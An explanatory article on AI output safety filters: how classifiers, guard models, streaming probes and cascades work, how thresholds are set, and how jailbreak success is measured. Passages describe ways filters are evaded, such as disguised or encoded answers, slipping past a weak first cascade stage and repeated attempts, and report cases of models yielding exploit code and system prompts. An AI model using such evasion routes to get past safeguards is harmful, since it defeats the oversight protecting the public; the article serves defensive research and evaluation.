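# Can output safety filters be bypassed by adversarial elicitation?

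## What is an output safety filter, and what counts as getting past it?

An output safety filter is a program that checks what an AI model, called the guarded model, has written and determines whether the text may reach the user. Companies that run chatbots use these filters to withhold information the model could otherwise give out, most prominently about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and about breaking into computer systems. Developers also train the model itself to decline dangerous requests, but people keep finding wordings that get it to answer anyway, and the filter is meant to catch those answers. Whether the same people can also get past the filter depends a good deal on what counts as getting past it.

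A harmless example helps to fix ideas. A school gives its pupils an AI assistant for homework. The teachers have loaded tomorrow's exam into it, together with the ten answers, so that it can set practice questions of the right kind. They have one rule: the assistant must not reveal the ten answers. (Whether it was wise to load them is another matter.)

### From prompt to user

Suppose a pupil asks for the answer to question four. The text she types is the prompt, and an input filter checks it for signs of a prohibited request before the model processes it. Input and output filters are usually classifiers. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, describes a classifier as a machine learning model trained to sort content into categories. It typically produces a score for how likely the text is to be prohibited, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system blocks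 the text. A lower threshold catches more cheating but also blocks more innocent homework questions.

If the prompt passes, it goes to the language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, given all the tokens so far. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because the model produces its answer one token at a time, a filter can start checking the answer well before it is finished.

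The model may well refuse, politely saying that it cannot discuss the exam. The output filter checks this refusal like any other text and lets it through. In a block, the model has complied, or has begun to, and a separate program withholds the text. The pupil may not be able to tell a block from a refusal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that users experience over-cautious blocks as the model refusing. When a request is blocked on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with strong filters against cyberattacks, the company notifies the user and sends the request to an older model instead.

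Research papers also blur the distinction between the two words. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that their guarded system, one of the best documented, "refuses" over 95% of jailbreaking attempts held out from its training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The 14% are refusals in the strict sense, but the filters account for the rise to over 95%.

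Their system closely follows the school example, with one classifier on the prompt and another on the output. The output classifier is a streaming classifier, which updates its classification at every token and can stop the answer midway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate input and output filters with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the output together with the conversation that led to it. To save money, it adds a cheap classifier in front that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. According to Kumari in *Explained*, a November 2026 article for Business Standard, OpenAI is developing a version that monitors the model's internal signals while it generates a response and can interrupt the response or block the model's use of outside tools.

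After the output filter passes text, the application's software still has to deliver it to the pupil's screen. Most chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so if a filter stops the answer halfway, the pupil has already seen the first half.

A slower check, on the user's account, takes place after the answer is delivered. *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists end-user monitoring alongside classifiers among the safeguards that its members use or study. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's public account of the work by Sharma and colleagues, gives the example of a user who repeatedly sets off the classifiers and whom staff then investigate. Such a review comes too late to stop an answer that has already leaked, but it makes repeated attempts risky.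 In the school's case, the teachers can also write a new exam if the log shows forty blocked requests from one pupil in one evening.

An attacker has to get through all these stages in the same attempt. The prompt has to pass the input filter and still get the model to write the prohibited text, and that text has to pass the output filter and still be useful to the attacker. These requirements conflict, since a request strange enough to evade the filter may also be too strange for the model to interpret correctly.

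### What counts as a bypass

A bypass occurs when prohibited content reaches the user in a usable form. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that causes a bypass. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms, but the distinction is useful because a fault in the delivery software can also release prohibited text without a jailbreak. Usable forms include more than plain English. For example, ten exam answers in French are a bypass if the pupil can read French or use a translation program.

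This definition excludes some results that people often report as successes, most commonly those where the model complies but the filter blocks the answer. A tester who works on the model alone sees all ten answers and records a success, even though the pupil, who uses the whole system, would see none of them. This may have inflated the success rates reported in much of the older literature. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) tested known attacks on a full pipeline with input and output filters and found that nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter. It concludes that earlier assessments may have overestimated the practical success of jailbreaks, which seems fair. But "at least one filter" is a generous standard for the defence, since a real product has only the filters its operator installed.

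In other cases the filter misses the text, but the text is worthless. Suppose the pupil's odd instructions get an answer to question four past the filter, but in a list of a dozen candidates with no hint as to which is right. Something has leaked, in a sense, yet she is no better prepared than before. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much an attack can degrade a model's answers. They applied two attacks that split up the request and disguise the output to Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard four-option science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but only to 49% under the other. So a defender cannot count on the disguise to ruin the content, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that ruin less of it.

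Finally, the user may obtain something that the policy permits. If the assistant explains how to solve quadratic equations, and question four is a quadratic equation, the pupil has received real help without anyone breaking a rule. Most disputes about actual products start with cases of this kind. Shortly after the release of Fable 5, a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, published screenshots of answers on sensitive topics and what was allegedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. The company has a good case on the system prompt because it publishes those prompts itself, as it pointed out in a July 2026 post on Fable 5's safeguards.

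In a harder case, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded on June 12, 2026 with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until the end of the month. Anthropic said the finding fell within what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through, which means a prompt can evade the classifier without producing anything the company considers dangerous. Anthropic added that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

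That argument is only partly convincing. The July post lists exploit development among the activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block, so the code, at least, looks like something the policy meant to withhold. The fact that weaker models can write it too suggests that the bypass did little harm, not that there was no bypass. It also matters who judges these cases. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers before release, complains that laboratories listen to reports but contest their severity and set the timetable for fixes on their own.

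It seems cleaner to treat a bypass as a yes-or-no matter, judged against the policy as it stood beforehand, and to measure the harm separately. The severity scale that Anthropic proposed in July measures the harm. Its leading criterion is capability gain, meaning how far the output takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a widely used piece of software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would rate as serious. The same behaviour from the model would rate zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

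### One leaked answer and a universal jailbreak

A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works on most prohibited requests in a domain, rather than just one. Sharma and colleagues define it as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses the safeguards on "the vast majority of queries" in a domain and draws out highly detailed and specific harmful information. They write that it effectively turns the model into a version without safeguards.

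They concentrate on universal jailbreaks because they think a non-expert could build a weapon with a model's help only if the model helped with nearly every question that came up along the way, in enough detail to act on. The answers would also have to be reliable, since a non-expert could not check them.

The exam is a poor guide here because each leaked answer earns marks on its own, whereas someone who has nine of the ten steps in a technical procedure, and no idea how to supply the tenth, may have nothing. If a jailbreak works on a share *f* of the questions in a domain, and a task raises *n* questions whose outcomes are independent, the chance that the jailbreak covers the whole task is *f* to the power *n*. For ten questions, a jailbreak that works nine times in ten covers the task about 35% of the time, and one that works half the time does so about once in a thousand. Real failures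 are not independent, and attackers rephrase and try again, so these numbers only illustrate how steeply the value of a jailbreak falls as it becomes less general.

The argument depends heavily on the attacker being a non-expert. A trained chemist stuck on a single step needs only one answer, so a narrow jailbreak is enough for her. Several narrow jailbreaks may also add up to a broad one. Anthropic's severity scale allows for both possibilities. Assessors may raise a rating when one output is dangerous enough by itself, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable, and also when a jailbreak combines with other known ones.

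There is no settled standard for how much of a domain a jailbreak must cover to be universal. In a public contest that Anthropic ran in February 2025, a universal jailbreak had to get detailed answers to all eight questions with one strategy. Four participants got all eight answers, but Anthropic judged that only one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, partly because the participant had supplied parts of the last answer himself, which came close to asking the model to confirm an answer he already had. Cunningham and colleagues count a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

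The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating framework of November 2026, which covers only cyberattacks, measures breadth in another way. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it gives the top score for scope to a jailbreak that works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack. A jailbreak that got a model to answer every question about writing malware, but no others, would be universal within that domain and still miss the top score. One developer's report that nobody has found a universal jailbreak may therefore be compatible with another's report that somebody has, because the two may define "universal" differently.

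### Ten answers and an open-ended subject

The school knows in advance the ten answers its filter has to stop. It cannot list every wording of them, since "forty-two" and "six times seven" give away the same answer, but a teacher with the answer key can tell whether a given text that reaches a pupil reveals one of the ten.

Nobody can draw up such a key for weapons chemistry. The relevant facts run into the thousands, many of them also appear in ordinary textbooks, and a model may produce a route that no one had thought to list. So developers describe kinds of content instead. Sharma and colleagues' example rules restrict acquiring, purifying and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals, but permit explaining high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals. In Anthropic's summary, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. The classifier has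 to sort the cases in between, and some of those depend on facts outside the text. In its July post, Anthropic observes that legitimate and harmful hacking work often differ in who is doing it and under what authorisation, which a filter can rarely determine from the text.

This difference affects testing. The school can try to extract each of its ten answers and know it has covered all the prohibited content, while a tester in weapons chemistry picks eight or ten questions and hopes they represent the rest.

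The short list has its own weakness. If the exam is multiple choice with four options per question, the complete answer key is only twenty bits of information, less than a computer normally uses to store three letters. An attacker could hide that much in almost any innocent-looking paragraph. By contrast, detailed instructions for a long laboratory procedure take pages, and an attacker has to get all of them past the filter in a form someone can still follow.

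## How does an output filter decide what to block?

The simplest output filter compares the model's text with a list of forbidden words or phrases. The school could put its ten answers on such a list and block any output that contains one of them. The comparison takes almost no computing time, and a teacher can read the list to see exactly what the filter will block. But the filter will also block much harmless text. If the answer to question four is 42, it will block every worksheet that contains that number, even if only as a page number.

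Single words are generally poor evidence of harm, so developers try to train filters not to rely on them. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2025) describes pairing dangerous training prompts with harmless ones that have nearly the same wording. For example, the team paired a request to make a bomb with a request to make a cake so that the filter would not learn to treat "make" as a warning sign.

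### Classifiers and guard models

A small text classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of words tend to go with harm. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a recent one. It is an encoder, a language model that reads the whole text in both directions at once and produces scores instead of text. In a single pass, it classifies the prompt and the response, assigns any harm to one of 14 categories and checks for 11 jailbreak strategies. The classifier has about 300 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, according to *Opir* (2026), a paper on a competing filter.

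That makes it 23 to 90 times smaller than the filters its developers compared it with, yet it had the second-best average F1 score on model responses among the open ones. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful), and a filter scores 100 only if both are perfect.

The larger filters in that comparison are guard models, which are general-purpose language models that a developer has fine-tuned, or trained further, to judge safety. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised fields, reports that Meta made the first Llama Guard from its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and the third from Llama 3.1. A guard model typically receives a written policy, the conversation and the response, and writes its verdict as text. The generative version of Qwen3Guard writes "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", names the category of harm and notes whether the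 response was a refusal. The Qwen Team trained it on 1.19 million examples and claims support for 119 languages and dialects.

The smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 82.0 on seven sets of English responses, while Meta's Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion, averaged 67.5. The gap probably overstates the difference in quality, because the Qwen Team ran the comparison itself and acknowledges that guard models and test sets often follow conflicting policies. A filter can therefore lose points for correctly applying a policy that differs from the test set's.

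A guard model's main drawback is the time and computing it takes. It writes its verdict one token at a time, so longer outputs keep the user waiting longer. *RealGuard* (2026) compares two guards of 8 billion parameters. One writes out its reasoning before the verdict and takes 792 milliseconds. The other reasons in its internal activations and takes 57 milliseconds, with a slightly higher F1 on prompts.

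*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives illustrative costs for separate filters of four sizes, ranging from 0.6% to 25% of the cost of running the guarded model. The real figures are confidential. A company whose filter adds a quarter to the cost of every request will want a cheaper one, and Anthropic has spent much of its effort since 2025 on finding one.

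### Judging an answer before it is finished

If a guard needs the complete answer, the operator must either hold the text back until the check is over or show it and risk having to retract it. A streaming classifier avoids this choice by using a small extra layer, called a head, to turn the network's internal state after each token into a score. Qwen3Guard also comes in a streaming version, which its developers found only modestly less accurate than the generative one.

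A streaming classifier checks the output at each token, using only the text so far. *NExT-Guard* (2026), in a comparison of such filters, gives the usual rule that one trigger anywhere makes the whole output unsafe. A tiny error rate per token can therefore become a noticeable one per answer. In Anthropic's sample of its own traffic, answers averaged 607 tokens. If a classifier gave a false alarm on one token in 100,000, independently each time, it would stop about 0.6% of innocent answers of that length. The true figure would differ because neighbouring tokens are far from independent.

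Training the classifier is also difficult because it requires a target for partial answers, even those only three words long, and a developer often knows only whether the finished answer was harmful.

### How Anthropic trained its classifiers

Sharma and colleagues dealt with both problems in the first Constitutional Classifiers. They call their rules on prohibited and permitted content a "constitution". For their chemical-weapons filter, the permitted list is much longer than the prohibited one. It even includes making counterfeit money, because the filter only targets chemical weapons and leaves counterfeiting to the guarded model's own training. Including the permitted categories raised the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%. A filter that hasn't learned to tell harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid blocking chemistry students, and a high threshold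 lets more attacks through.

Models then generate training data from the rules, so no one has to collect real attacks. A helpful-only model, one trained to be useful but not to refuse, writes requests in every category of the constitution and then answers them. Another model removes any refusals. Software then augments this data by rewriting the examples without changing their meaning. It translates them, paraphrases them, changes the system prompt or wraps them in known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these methods. A harmful answer translated into Portuguese keeps the label of the English original, so the classifier learns that the language doesn't affect the label.

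The classifier starts as a copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, taken before safety training. Copies taken after safety training did worse. Sharma and colleagues suspect that a narrower rule is harder to train into a model that has already been trained to treat all talk of explosives as harmful.

They trained the output classifier by minimising this loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse:

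$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here *t* stands for the tokens of an answer, *T* for the number of tokens, and *y* for the answer's label, 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. After the first *T′* tokens, the classifier estimates the probability *p* that the complete answer will be harmful. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) measures the error in that estimate. It equals −log *p* for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. If the answer is harmful, an estimate of 90% gives a BCE of 0.11 and an estimate of 10% gives 2.3. The loss sums BCE over every position, so it is lower when the classifier's estimates become accurate early in the answer.

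NTP is the ordinary next-token-prediction loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the words of the answer. Although the filter doesn't need to predict the answer, training includes this term as a regulariser, to discourage the network from fitting quirks of the training examples at the expense of what it has already learned about language. The constant λ sets the term's weight.

After each token, the classifier produces a raw score *z*, called a logit, which the sigmoid function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts to a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50% and a logit of 3 becomes 95%. *p* can be either the probability at the current token or the highest probability so far. The highest so far better matches how the filter works in use, because a stopped answer stays stopped even if the next sentence would have been harmless. But using it means that only the highest-scoring token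 affects training, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore start with the current probability and shift gradually to the highest so far over the first three quarters of training.

The researchers chose a classifier with a scoring head for outputs because it was simpler to run during generation, although one that gave its verdict as a predicted word was more accurate on both inputs and outputs in their tests. The output classifier does seem to stop answers in time, at least on older attacks. Of 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, an AI grader found that 117 already contained harmful information when the classifier cut them off.

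### Reading the model's own activations

A separate classifier has to process text that the guarded model has already processed. At each token, every layer of the guarded model produces activations, a list of numbers that represent what the model has computed from the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and treats the total as a logit.

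In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on all layers of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate filter, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

Their January 2026 system puts such a probe in front of a larger classifier. To train it, they had to fix a weakness in the 2025 loss, which applied the final label to every token. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something prohibited, that loss pushes the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%.

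Cunningham and colleagues first smooth the scores. They replace each logit during training by $\bar{z}_t$, its average over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot condemn an answer on its own. Then they weight the positions unequally:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} w_t \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\ \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s} \exp(\bar{z}_s/\tau)}$$

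The weights are computed with a softmax, so they add up to 1 and are largest at the positions where the probe's harm score is highest. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights are concentrated on those positions. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

Suppose the smoothed logits at three points in an answer are −4, −4 and 3. The last point gets 99.8% of the weight. If the answer is harmful, the low scores in its harmless opening add almost nothing to the loss, which is only about 0.05. If the answer is harmless, the high score is a false alarm and accounts for nearly all of the loss, which is about 3. This weighting suits streaming, where one false alarm is enough to ruin an answer.

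When the probe is in use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window. Each new average combines the latest score with the previous average, so the system needs to store only one number between tokens.

On roughly 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier red-teaming, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, only slightly more than a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The two tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

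How well a probe resists deliberate attempts to fool it is less clear. Anthropic says in its public summary that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. In an earlier study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that a probe might do worse than a separate filter under direct attack, partly because it belongs to the model the attacker is manipulating. The later red-teaming tested the probe and classifier together, so its results don't show which view is right.

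### The cascade and its final score

In the 2026 system, the probe is the cheap first stage. Exchanges that score above a first threshold go on to an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which can recognise a disguised answer by the request that produced it. About 5.5% of traffic got that far in Anthropic's trial. The system then combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \cdot z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \cdot z_{\text{classifier}}$$

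The school could run the same design. Suppose, using invented thresholds and scores, that it sends an exchange to the larger classifier when the probe's logit exceeds 0, and blocks when the final score exceeds 1. A pupil asks for help with a quadratic equation much like question four, and the probe gives 1.2. The larger classifier scores the whole exchange as ordinary homework, at −2. The final score is 0.55 × 1.2 + 0.45 × (−2) = −0.24, so the system doesn't block the explanation. Two sentences later, the assistant starts to state the exam answer. The probe now gives 2.6 and the classifier gives 3. The final score rises to 0.55 × 2.6 + 0.45 × 3 = 2.78, so the system stops the response.

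Now suppose she words her request so that the probe's score never rises above −1. The larger classifier would have scored the answer at 6, enough for a final score of 2.15 and a block, but it never runs because the probe's score is too low to trigger it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who can reliably get past the weak first stage never has to get past the strong one. The remedy is to set the first threshold low and accept many needless referrals, which use some extra compute but don't disturb users.

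A cascade's average compute is that of its first stage plus that of its second stage multiplied by the share of traffic that reaches the second stage. For example, if a probe uses 0.1% of the guarded model's compute, a large classifier uses 25%, and the probe refers 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, the cascade uses 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5%. Anthropic reports roughly 1% for the real system on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

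Other companies divide the work differently. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage in OpenAI's GPT-5 system was a fast classifier that only determined whether the content concerned biology. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade for Google's Gemini models in which a probe clears prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and leaves the rest to a language model. In one configuration, about 8% of cases went to the language model.

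The probes built by Kramár and colleagues look for cyberattacks in prompts rather than outputs, but long outputs would probably cause one of the same problems. Probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, where averaging over thousands of harmless tokens can hide a short harmful passage. Using the highest score instead of the average helped with length. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques did not significantly improve results against adaptive attackers, who change their attack in response to the filter.

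### Where to set the threshold

All these designs except the word list produce a score or a graded verdict, so the operator has to set a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall (the share of harmful items the filter catches) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless items it blocks). The best balance between the two depends on the policy.

Qwen3Guard shows this with two settings. Strict mode treats text labeled "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. On one set of English prompts, the largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The Qwen Team's headline average of 90.0 takes the better mode's score on each of the seven sets. An operator has to pick one mode, and either mode alone averages about 86 across the seven sets, slightly below a competing filter's 87.0.

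Sharma and colleagues tuned Anthropic's first prototype for robustness, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. For the improved version, they set limits on wrongful blocking in advance, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point of extra blocks on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT exchanges.

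The improved filter raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The refusal figure is approximate because it represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Most of the computation went to reading prompts, which averaged over 19,000 tokens, about thirty times the length of the answers.

For the 2026 system, Anthropic ran a shadow deployment, a trial in which a filter scores real traffic without acting on the scores. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. About 5.5% of requests reached the larger classifier, so fewer than one in a hundred of those were flagged.

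Set against the earlier 0.38%, this is the 87% reduction that Anthropic advertises. But the two figures come from different traffic and from filters with different rules. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design and compared it with its successors, and that comparison is more modest about refusals and more impressive about cost:

| Design | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Production requests refused, per million |
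|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 730 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 380 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 360 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 500 |

By this measure, refusals fell by just under a third from the older design to the final one, and the cascade without a probe refused even fewer requests. The computation required fell by more than 96%.

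Some of the 500 flags per million requests are correct. Anthropic's summary describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, including any real attacks. How many of the flags were right depends on how rare attacks are. If one request in 20,000 were a real attempt to get weapons information, a million requests would contain 50 such attempts. If a filter caught all 50 and raised 500 flags in total, 90% of its flags would still be wrong.

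An average over all traffic also hides who gets blocked. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. A filter that someone asking for recipes will rarely notice may therefore block a research chemist's questions every day. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones were not capable enough to recognize harmless chemistry.

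## What does a test on candidate outputs measure, and what does it leave out?

To test its exam filter, the school could write 500 texts that each give away one of the ten answers, add 10,000 ordinary homework answers, and run the filter on all of them. The school doesn't need to run the assistant or have pupils attack it. This is called a candidate-output test, or gate-level evaluation. Most of the accuracy figures that developers publish for filters come from this kind of test.

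The tester sets the threshold first, using the harmless texts, so that the filter wrongly blocks no more than an agreed share of them. Without that step the result would mean little, since a filter that blocks everything catches every harmful text. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set the classifiers they compared on stored attacks to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The tester then counts how many harmful texts the filter catches at that threshold. The result is its recall:

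$$R = P(\text{block} \mid \text{harmful output drawn from the test set})$$

What the school actually wants to know is how likely a pupil with a free evening is to end up with the exam answers:

$$S(B) = \max_{\text{strategies within budget } B} P(\text{usable prohibited content reaches the attacker})$$

The budget *B* covers whatever limits the attacker, such as time, money, skill or the number of attempts before someone closes her account. *S* contains a maximum because an attacker uses the best method she can find, whereas recall is an average over the texts the tester happened to collect.

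### Four assumptions behind the figure

Recall on a test set can predict the result of even a single attempt only if the outputs that attackers obtain resemble that set. They often don't, and a filter can score respectably for reasons that no longer hold under attack. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) describe a streaming output filter whose first version averaged an F1 of 72.8 on six standard sets of responses, ahead of the 68.9 reported for Llama Guard 4. They then tested it on 332 pairs of answers, each pair replying to the same prompt, with only one answer turning harmful partway through. The filter flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged the harmless answer alone.

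A filter that relied on the answers but classified them poorly would have got some pairs backwards, marking the harmful answer safe and the safe one harmful. Lenin and colleagues conclude that their filter based its verdicts mostly on the prompt, which both answers share. In its training data, 97.8% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so it could do well using little of each answer. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of filters in Southeast Asian languages, also found that harmful prompts made filters more likely to flag the response, whatever it contained.

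The length of test answers can mislead in the same way. Some streaming filters block only after a long run of suspicious tokens. Lenin and colleagues point out that such filters score well on test sets full of long harmful answers but cannot catch an answer of one to three tokens. They add that the average score doesn't show this failure because short harmful answers are rare in most test sets. Such a filter would miss the answer "42", which is among the content the school prohibits.

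Using recall also assumes that the meaning is in the text the filter judges. If the pupil and the assistant have agreed to replace each answer with the name of a fruit, the output looks like a shopping list to anyone who hasn't seen the agreement. An exchange classifier relies less on this assumption because it also takes the conversation as input.

A third assumption is that the harm lies in a single output. Because the test classifies each text separately, it can miss a pupil who collects harmless-looking fragments over a week and combines them at home.

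Finally, an output filter can only work if it judges the same text that the user receives. Cunningham and colleagues report that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure created effective jailbreaks during development and red-teaming. A test that passes texts directly to the classifier cannot detect such bugs, however many texts it uses.

### What a hundred attempts do to 99%

Suppose all four assumptions hold and the filter has 99% recall. One harmful output then has a 1% chance of getting through. If the attacker makes *n* attempts, each produces a harmful output, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

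$$1 - R^n = 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

for a hundred attempts. She has an even chance after 69.

Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a filter may well give the same result every time a question is asked in the same words. In the extreme case, the filter always misses 1% of questions and always catches the rest. An attacker who asks one random question a hundred times then has a 1% chance of success, the same as if she had asked it once.

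*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the cases in between. It lets the chance of success vary across questions following a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for unknown probabilities, with parameters α and β. As the attacker's number of tries *n* on one question grows, her chance of failing every time shrinks only in proportion to *n* to the power −α, much more slowly than the exponential fall under independence. The last row of this table applies the model with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9. The average miss rate is still 1%, but most questions have a rate near zero and a few have a much higher one.

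| Filter | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% recall, independent attempts | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% recall, independent attempts | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99% recall on average, one question repeated | 7% | 22% | 37% |

So 63% is too high for an attacker who blindly repeats herself, but the same dependence helps her once an attempt has worked. In the example behind the last row, a question that has got through once has a 10% chance of getting through on the next try, ten times the average. Persistent weaknesses help an attacker who needs many answers, as with a universal jailbreak. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore suggests also measuring an attack's reliability by counting it as successful only if all *k* attempts work.

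Attackers also learn from being blocked. They can reword the request, and if half an answer appears before the block, they have a good idea which part caused it. An adaptive attacker moves towards the outputs that the filter handles worst, so the 1% average is not a sensible starting point for her. The arithmetic gives a figure that is too high for a script that resends the same request, and quite possibly far too low for a patient expert.

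Repeated attempts give the grader, as well as the filter, more chances to make a mistake. If a grader mistakes 1% of worthless outputs for successes, a hundred independent attempts against a perfect filter will produce at least one reported success 63% of the time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeatedly sending unchanged requests to language models appeared to succeed for 100% of the requests when the grader only looked for refusal phrases. The figure was 50% with a stricter grader and 42% in an informal review by hand. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks, so a success rate reported without those details is hard to use.

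### Seven thousand stored attacks

In the best-documented recent test of this kind, the attack success rate against Cunningham and colleagues' best probe was 1.4%, or roughly 100 of about 7,000 stored exchanges. In each exchange, a human red-teamer had tried to get information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers included only red-teamers whose exchanges had not been used in training.

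This set is more demanding than most because people hoping to earn a bounty wrote the attacks. The classifiers received the prompts along with the answers. Ordinary users would get through far less often. Still, several features of the test make 1.4% a poor estimate of a determined attacker's success rate.

The most obvious omission is the timing of the flag. The grader assessed the whole answer, but the scoring rule counted a flag at any point in it as a successful defence. A probe that raised its flag in the last sentence, after the user had already seen the full instructions, would have got full credit. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this may understate the attack success rate. The size of the effect is hard to guess, but if the probe were late as often as Anthropic's 2025 output classifier, which stopped about 1.2% of jailbreak outputs too late, the rate would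 rise from 1.4% to about 2.6%.

The meaning of the 1.4% also depends on its denominator, which the paper does not specify. The grading removed refusals and answers too vague to be harmful. If the denominator still includes them, the probe's miss rate on harmful outputs is higher than 1.4%. For example, it would be 2.8% if half the exchanges contained harmful answers.

Because the exchanges were recorded beforehand, attackers could not react to the probe by varying a failed attack or by following a successful one with the next question. The researchers also cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so we can learn little from the result about longer conversations.

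The 1.4% success rate on stored exchanges can't be converted into a rate for live red-teaming, or the reverse, so comparing them doesn't show whether these omissions make live results look worse, as one might expect. Live red-teaming of the finished cascade yielded one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, while a 1.4% rate would predict nearly 2,800 successes. But a stored exchange counts as a success if one answer gets through, whereas a high-risk vulnerability has to work on more than five questions out of eight.

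### When the labels are wrong

Even on its own texts, a test measures recall correctly only if the labels are right, and many of them are doubtful. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their filter on test sets. They attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to differences between the test set's policy and their own, with some errors in both groups. About two thirds were real mistakes by the filter.

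Developers have an interest in blaming the test, and here they judged the disputes by their own rules. But other teams have reached similar conclusions about other test sets. *GLiGuard* attributes a substantial share of its filter's apparent errors on prompts to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives an example of an answer that was labelled safe in a dataset even though it presented a kitchen remedy as a treatment for diabetes. *Safety-Flag* (2026) combines seven test sets whose policies differ, so it keeps the original labels and reports each set's results separately.

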